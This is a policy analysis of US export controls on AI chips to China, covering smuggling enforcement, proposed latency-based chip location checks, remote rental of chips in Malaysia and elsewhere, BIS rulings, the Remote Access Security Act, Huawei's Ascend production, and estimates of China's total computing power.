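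The Commerce and Justice Departments claim an "extremely strong track record", citing 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump and an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. The penalty figure covers all export control cases, and large settlements can dominate it. The chip-design software company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university, but that case did not involve smuggled GPUs. The prosecutions are better evidence of effort, although they show only that BIS catches some smugglers, often after the chips are gone.

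### Checking where a chip is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls rely on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do this. Location verification, which the Chip Security Act would encourage, is meant to fill part of that gap.

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be at most 150 kilometers away for each millisecond between sending the number and receiving the answer. Relaying the message through another computer only adds delay, so it cannot make a distant chip appear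 closer.

The method suits Singapore and southern Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so any chip that responds to a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds is outside China. The method works less well near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within one millisecond, including the time it takes to sign the response, to prove it is outside China. Networks of trusted servers close to data centers would help, but someone would have to build and protect them.

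A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer location checks for a chip in Shanghai. More simply, the smuggler could keep the chip off the internet. The government would then have to treat a failure to respond as suspicious, even though the chip might be in storage, switched off or on a secure private network. Location checks would mostly give inspectors a list of chips to look for. That would still be a large improvement, because a dummy server with a real serial number cannot produce the missing chip's signature.

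Nvidia's H100 and later chips already contain keys for a security feature called confidential computing, so a software update could add location checks to many existing chips, though owners of smuggled chips could refuse it. *5G CATS* proposes using 5G mobile networks to authorize chips instead, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the round-the-clock surveillance that international inspectors use for nuclear material. Cameras and seals don't rely on the chip's hardware or software, but they require access to the building.

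Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers and hostile governments a way into important computers and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong argument against disabling chips remotely, but a weaker one against a location check that only measures a delay. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help data center operators confirm where their chips were. Requiring such software would still carry a commercial risk, because customers may object to a chip that reports to a server they do not control, and any added software can contain flaws.

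A location check would not detect a company in Hangzhou using a chip in Malaysia over the internet, because the chip is where its owner says it is.

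## Renting restricted chips in foreign data centers

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia does not have to bring them into China. Until November 2026, it could lawfully train models there on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although selling it those chips requires a license that BIS would almost certainly refuse. Chinese companies probably got more computing power from renting chips abroad than from smuggled chips.

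### How a rental works

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced one batch of chips from Nvidia to a Chinese user. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a California company that assembles servers. Aivres sold 32 server racks containing the chips for about $100 million to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, which put them in a data center in Jakarta. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. INF Tech used the roughly 2,300 chips, 72 per rack, to train AI for finance and science, as Tan notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis.

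In a typical deal, a non-Chinese operator owns the chips, runs the building and handles repairs. The customer's engineers log in over the internet, upload their programs and data, and download the results. A Singapore data center executive called this arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a legal way to use it, according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times report.

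When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, only data crosses the border. The 15 trillion tokens of text needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier take up roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 hours. The finished model is about 140 gigabytes and takes two minutes to send back. Video files are much larger, and some Chinese engineers have reportedly flown abroad with suitcases full of hard drives.

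Network delays do not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk argues that they probably do. The chips need fast links to one another, but they can all be in one building, and the engineers who start the run can be anywhere. Delay would be a serious problem only if a company spread one run across several distant sites. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad are a more likely obstacle, because they make it hard to train a model overseas on data from users in China.

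Tan also doubts that individual rentals are large enough to matter much, since INF Tech's 2,300 chips are far too few to train a new frontier model. But together they have the arithmetic speed of about 5,200 H100s, enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model in about five weeks.

Other rentals are much larger. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, arranged to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through an operator called Aolani Cloud. The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026) puts the cost of the hardware at $2.5 billion. The cluster is about as fast as 82,000 H100s, which is close to the combined speed of all the licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending in October 2026. It could perform 10²⁶ operations in five weeks, about 16 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model needs.

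### Why renting was not exporting

The EAR cover goods, software and technical knowledge, and BIS has long treated computing power as a service. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts a company describes. BIS concluded that the service was outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

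BIS told the company that a cloud provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality and was not the exporter if a customer sent the results of a calculation abroad. A provider that gave customers controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would still be exporting those. Americans also needed a license for any service they knew would directly help with missile work in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In May 2025 BIS warned that its controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses could apply to training AI models for Chinese companies. But these controls depend on what the provider or chip seller knows and do not cover an ordinary commercial model.

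BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign customer who sends data to a program on an American server and gets processed data back has not received the program, so no software has been exported. The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services.

These opinions fit modern AI rentals imperfectly. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 described a system that moved each customer's work among many machines, so nobody could tell which one a customer was using. It also said the provider could not see what the customer was running. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, by contrast, is a known set of chips set aside for a known customer. The main argument still applies to both, because the operator ships nothing to the customer. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access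 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) confirms that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from serving users in places that could not import the chips.

The 2009 letter also shows that BIS could restrict remote use by setting conditions on the hardware. One license exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, even over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply where individual machines in a cloud could not be distinguished, but it did not question its power to impose such conditions. Tan argues that BIS could have attached similar conditions to exports of AI chips but generally chose not to.

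### Whose chips and which country

The legal position depended on who owned the chips and where they were. The table shows the position just before the remote access rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Renting in the United States | US cloud company | Lawful, because nobody exports the chips |
| Building a data center in the United States | Chinese company's US subsidiary | Lawful, for the same reason |
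| Renting abroad from a US hyperscaler | US cloud company | Lawful if the company could lawfully send the chips there |
| Renting from a third-country operator | Operator headquartered outside China and other restricted countries | Lawful if the operator obtained the chips lawfully |
| Buying through a subsidiary abroad | Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | License required |

When Nvidia sells chips to Amazon for a data center in Virginia, the chips never leave the country, and BIS has few tools to control who uses them. Reuters found in 2024 that Chinese universities and research institutes had sought access to restricted chips through Amazon's cloud, often using intermediaries. One of them, Shenzhen University, spent about $28,000. Hale's *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI* quotes Amazon as saying that it complied with all applicable US laws, which was probably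 true. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may even build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

Chinese companies nevertheless rent mostly elsewhere. Tan suggests they want to avoid American surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners outside the United States, which could include a Chinese developer's programs or training data.

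In Southeast Asia, many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. Tencent has also rented in Japan, where it agreed in December 2025 to pay a local cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is $80,000 per chip, compared with roughly $70,000 per chip for the hardware in ByteDance's Malaysian cluster. Such a contract is a commitment comparable to buying the machines, but Tencent would have needed a license only if it had bought the chips for its own data center in Japan.

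### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

That license requirement took effect in November 2023, but BIS made its status unclear in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part that covered the fastest chips into a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, some companies asked whether the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries had ended too. BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that exporters still needed licenses to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere outside the United States.

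By then some subsidiaries may have bought chips without licenses. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) repeats a claim that they bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, blames BIS's decision not to enforce some of its controls and says the same gap let subsidiaries order chips from TSMC. The article suggests these purchases could explain a 366 percent jump in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. Smuggling or purchases by Malaysian operators could also explain the jump, so it is weak evidence for the claim.

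The guidance mainly affected new purchases, because BIS said that bona fide operators otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice". This includes operators that may have received chips without a valid license, according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### How much Chinese companies rent

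Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American ones, and none would say. Researchers have to rely on press reports, company announcements and tender documents.

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could remotely use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, including a cluster that the American company Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It added ranges for data centers elsewhere in Asia, Europe and the United States, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. It then calculated the estimate by repeatedly drawing random values from all these ranges. The Johor cluster contributes the most uncertainty, and the multiplier is largely a guess.

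*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a wider range, from about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported rentals. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million. Removing the chips that leading American AI companies use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million. This is the amount available for anyone to rent, so it is a ceiling on Chinese use. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

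In a December 2026 report, the Center for Technology and Statecraft found that about 13 percent of remote access came from data centers in the United States, according to Rogelberg. The center attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips in the United States by the end of the year. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips. Some of these chips may be unrelated to Chinese AI development, because ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's American business.

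If ByteDance accounts for between half and all of the American share, the center's central figures imply that Chinese companies rent roughly 460,000 to 920,000 Blackwells worldwide, or 1 million to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate from earlier in the year, allowing for some growth.

SemiAnalysis forecasts that large Chinese cloud companies will double their leasing of foreign data centers between 2026 and 2029. It also expects Chinese spending on computing in US data centers to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That spending figure is hard to reconcile with the center's estimate, because at the price of the Malaysian hardware, 60,000 chips would cost about $4 billion, and even 200,000 would cost only $14 billion. SemiAnalysis may be counting the full value of contracts that last several years.

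Most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia, above all in Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal described several large sites there, from Johor to Senawang, that serve Chinese AI companies (recounted in Parekh 2026). Johor is just across the water from Singapore, where land and electricity are scarce. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*). Not all of that capacity holds AI chips or serves Chinese customers.

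### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the best American ones. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).

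If a Thai company had bought the chips lawfully and rented them to Moonshot for remote use, neither company would have broken US export rules. But it would have been a violation if someone had lied to get the chips to Thailand, or if the Thai company's ultimate parent was Chinese. Because the official did not name the company, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. Chinese companies certainly could get access to Blackwell chips by completely legal means, as Stanciuc concludes from Kimi K3, but an unproven accusation of illegal conduct is poor evidence that Moonshot did so.

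*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) says that Nvidia knew Chinese developers were using Blackwell chips and helped them optimize their models. Such help would be unsurprising if the developers were renting the chips legally.

The White House official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies used Nvidia chips abroad. They started one list of countries with black markets that sent chips to China and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The second list was an unusual task for enforcement staff, since remote access was generally legal.

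### Attempts to control rental before November 2026

The Commerce Department made its first major proposal on rentals in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's executive order on AI had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for such models. The department based the proposal on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, not on export control law. The proposal would have given the government much better information about rentals from American companies, but it would not have covered an independent foreign operator such as Aolani. In April 2026, ChinaTalk was still calling for the department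 to put it into effect.

The US government had more influence where chip sales already needed a license. In 2024 it pressed G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, G42 would otherwise have lost its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Most Malaysian operators needed no license, so the government could not pressure them in the same way.

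The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have changed that by limiting how many chips most countries could import. Close allies such as Japan had no limit. Most other countries, including Malaysia, could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A country could double its allowance by aligning its own export controls with those of the United States. The 36,000 B200s in ByteDance's Malaysian cluster have a combined TPP of about 1.3 billion, which would have exceeded Malaysia's basic three-year limit.

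Large American cloud companies could have avoided the country limits if BIS approved them as trusted operators, though BIS would still have restricted how much of their computing power they put in these countries. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the effect on Chinese customers would depend partly on which companies BIS approved. The limits would not have affected Tencent's rental in Japan.

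BIS also planned to control the parameters of the most powerful models. A Chinese company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model on controlled chips abroad could have needed a license to transfer the parameters to China. But BIS exempted models whose parameters were public, and Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their models.

The Trump administration stopped the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because it feared the chips would be diverted to China, but it shelved the rule.

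### The Remote Access Security Act

Doubts about BIS's legal powers may explain some of the delay, since Congress wrote the export control laws mainly for physical goods and technology. BIS can regulate rental abroad indirectly by setting conditions on the sale of the chips, as it did in November 2026. It has no similar way to control chips that stay in the United States.

The *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS that power. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that this use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It would therefore treat chips in Virginia the same way as chips in Johor. The definition includes reckless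 and negligent access, though the bill does not lower the standard of intent for a criminal conviction.

The bill covers more than China and AI chips, but it would restrict nothing until BIS decided which items, users and uses to cover. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed of the security risk and economic effects of any planned regulation, but it would not need their approval. Foreign adversaries would lose remote access to technology they are barred from acquiring physically only if BIS used its new power, although FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, says they "can no longer reach" it because of the bill.

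Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the first version of the bill in April 2024. The House passed it, but it stalled in the Senate. Lawler tried again in April 2025 with Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, and other members of both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new bill 51 to 0 that week, according to Lawler's office. The full House passed it in January 2026. All 22 votes against it came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026), and another 39 members did not vote.

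Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by early December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the measures "on the way". The new defense bill may supersede it because, according to McGuire, that bill would require licenses for remote access, whereas the act would let the Commerce Department decide whether to require them.

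## Chinese-made chips and China's total computing power

Chinese companies would have little reason to license, smuggle or rent American chips if Chinese factories made enough good ones. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. It increasingly relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

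### What limits production

The best chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength, so they can't print the finest patterns in one pass. SMIC therefore splits these patterns into parts and prints them one after another. Every extra pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, which lowers output and raises costs.

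SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC's process for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, fits about 224 million. In the full study that Somala and Bye summarize, Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030 because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

Large chips are especially hard for SMIC to make. One defect can ruin a die (a single piece of silicon), and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area in square centimeters. Huawei's 910C has two dies of roughly 665 square millimeters each, and its newer 950 has two of roughly 400. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, but if it were 0.2, about 26 percent of the larger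 dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones. The smaller design would then yield about 70 percent more usable silicon from the same wafer. Real factories do better than the formula because they can sell some damaged dies with the faulty parts switched off.

Memory is currently the tightest limit on production. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the largest Chinese memory maker, has only just begun to mass-produce HBM. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip.

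Huawei has relied on foreign suppliers more than is commonly thought. A teardown of the 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calls it a common misconception that the 910C is made in China.

Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows what the memory shortage does.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
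|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, a third of the chips, which provide more than 40 percent of the total arithmetic speed, need foreign HBM that Huawei can't count on having in 2027.

### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

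The TPP figures below use the BIS formula. The power figures include each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the system, such as processors and network equipment.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Power per chip (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3,200 | 1.5 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 1,600 | No figure |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 | 1.8 (projected) |
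| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | 2.0 |

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C because Huawei cut the silicon in each chip by about 40 percent. The 950 supports shorter number formats that AI developers increasingly use, but its speed on 4-bit numbers is less than a sixth of that of the B300, the fastest Blackwell chip.

The 950DT does much better on memory bandwidth, with more than 80 percent of the H200's. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic. Like Nvidia's H20, the 950DT is therefore more competitive for generating answers than for conventional training. The 950PR is relatively stronger in arithmetic, and Huawei intends it for processing prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth.

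Chinese developers often get less performance from an Ascend chip than its specifications indicate. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, dates from 2018 but is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

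### How many chips Huawei makes

Analysts agree fairly closely about 2025 and disagree more about later years.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips, Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | No figure |
| Ascend chips, Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Share of Nvidia's compute, Epoch AI | No figure | Under 4% (about 0.5% with Chinese HBM only) | About 1% with Chinese HBM only |
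| Share of Nvidia's compute, Council on Foreign Relations | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The higher projection is from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls. Its forecast of 4 million chips in 2027 looks high. The stockpile of 10 million HBM stacks was enough for at most two million Ascends, so Huawei would need at least twice that much HBM in a single year, or would have to make most of its chips without HBM. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 matches Huawei's own shipment forecast, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

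The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output to shrink as a share of Nvidia's, even though Huawei makes more chips every year, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Epoch AI's figures don't show the same trend. It puts Huawei's output at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, including chips with stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM or with slower memory. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, it expects Huawei's share to rise from about 0.5 percent in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028. In one of Epoch AI's more optimistic cases for Huawei, the company smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and its output is still only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In another, Chinese memory production grows eighteenfold between 2026 and 2030, and Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a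 fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. A lot could change in four years, but Huawei would still be behind if the forecast were off by a factor of two or three.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, using optical links between racks, so any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. According to TechSpot's *Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outpace Nvidia in the AI race, study suggests*, the Huawei system has nearly twice the 16-bit arithmetic speed of the NVL72, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

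It needs more than five times as many chips to do this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* puts the system's power use at 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the NVL72. Each calculation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much energy.

High power use is a smaller handicap in China than it would be in the United States. According to SemiAnalysis, China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. Electricity is also cheap there, at about $56 a megawatt-hour in some regions in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. At that price, running 170 megawatts of Ascend servers for a year would cost about $83 million, excluding cooling. That is small next to the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates as the capital cost of a Huawei site that size. The main expense is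 the chips, which are also scarce, and linking them together uses more of them.

Huawei planned to ship a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, in the fourth quarter of 2026. At that size, the system can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and messages between distant chips have to share links that may be congested. Huawei advertises about one terabyte per second per chip, but this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

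The design is better suited to models made up of many "experts", only a few of which process each token. Many recent models are built this way. Engineers can spread the experts across thousands of chips, so that each chip stores and runs only a small part of the model. If the software keeps most traffic between neighboring chips, the slow long-distance links matter less. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how often this works, and Epoch AI doesn't think the available results justify assuming that larger systems make up for the chips' weakness.

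### Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the controls to faster Chinese chip production, and *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that reached a similar conclusion about suppliers. In August 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That claim was at least premature, because Huawei's best chip that year contained TSMC silicon and Korean memory.

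Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of advanced AI chip sales in China had dropped from 95 percent to zero. Washington's licensing decisions explain only part of the drop, because Beijing was discouraging purchases of the chips Washington allowed. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, which aren't counted in sales inside China, so Chinese developers depend on Nvidia more than its market share suggests.

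In May 2024, China's state chip fund registered a third phase of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), Reuters reported. That was roughly as much as its first two phases combined.

DeepSeek's experience is the most concrete evidence, and it is mixed. When the company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. By September 2026 it was planning a data center in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and a company that could buy Blackwells freely would be unlikely to order so many. But DeepSeek could use the cluster mainly for inference, so the order doesn't show that it has solved its training problems.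 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing was pursuing self-reliance anyway. The government set up its chip fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 aimed to replace many imported chips. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the AI chip controls and some months before BIS put the company on the Entity List. These events show that a Chinese AI chip industry would exist without the October 2022 rules, but they are weak evidence of how fast it would have grown or whether companies like DeepSeek would have chosen to use its products.

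*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, matched the names of Chinese organizations that BIS had added to the Entity List and two related lists to a database of companies' customers and suppliers. It then compared listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones from three years before each listing to three years after.

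The listed companies lost American suppliers but found new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers ended up about the same. Non-American companies that already supplied them also earned more revenue, particularly those in countries allied with the United States. One example in the study is ASML. Chinese customers cut off from American equipment bought more of its machines for several years before the Dutch government restricted those too.

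The study is useful here because it compares listed companies with unlisted ones. If companies had switched only because Beijing pushed all of them to buy Chinese, the two groups would have changed suppliers at about the same rate. They didn't, which suggests that the listings themselves caused some of the switching. Beijing may have pushed listed companies harder, though, and the study can't rule that out. It also counts supplier relationships without measuring the quality of what the new suppliers sold. Its supply chain data end in 2023, and most of the listed companies were in telecommunications, transportation and electronics. A telecom company's switch to Chinese circuit boards is weak evidence about whether SMIC can replace TSMC.

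Crosignani and colleagues also found substantial costs for American suppliers. Their share prices fell by 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million per supplier on average and $130 billion in total. Revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent. The suppliers didn't find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries within three years, and they dropped many Chinese customers who were not on any list, perhaps because they feared breaking the rules by accident. Nvidia has been an exception because demand for AI chips elsewhere has been so strong.

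The chip controls gave Huawei customers, but the equipment controls and the HBM rules kept it from making enough chips to serve them. The critics are therefore probably right about demand. Chinese companies are buying more Ascends and putting more work into the software than they would have with free access to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive, as developers find its faults and Huawei fixes them. The critics are less convincing if they mean that China can now supply itself. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's 2026 output would be about half a percent of Nvidia's, not counting chips that use slower memory.

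### The Horinger data center

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the center's computing power from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which limits how much power the servers inside can use. Moving fans and water vapor above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running.

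Four buildings have enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three are operating. Cottier and Bye didn't see the chips, so they assumed each building held the models Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimate about 105,000 of the 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

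Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Given the range of estimates for Horinger, the share could be from 3 to 12 percent. Two other Chinese sites, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, may be slightly larger than Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none close to Colossus 2. ByteDance's rented cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia is about as fast as all of Horinger and would use less than half as much electricity.

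A fourth building should open in December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents and use 351 megawatts once both are open. The fifth building accounts for 135 of those megawatts but only 37,000 of the H100-equivalents. It would use about 70 percent more power per H100-equivalent than the buildings running today, because Epoch AI assumes it will hold 950DTs, which are slower than the 910C. Huawei may well have better chips by 2028.

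### China's total compute

The Center for Technology and Statecraft counts six ways China gets compute. Rogelberg describes renting it inside the United States as the smallest. No agency publishes a combined total, but existing estimates can be added to get a rough figure.

In its smuggling study, Epoch AI says that the nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in documented cases equal about a quarter of what China had acquired through legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. That puts the legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

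| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | about 1.2 million | Through 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Through 2025 |
| Rented chips | about 1.03 million | April 2026 |
| Huawei's new production | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Licensed H200s | 80,000 to 96,000 | August to October 2026 |
| Total | about 3.9 million | |

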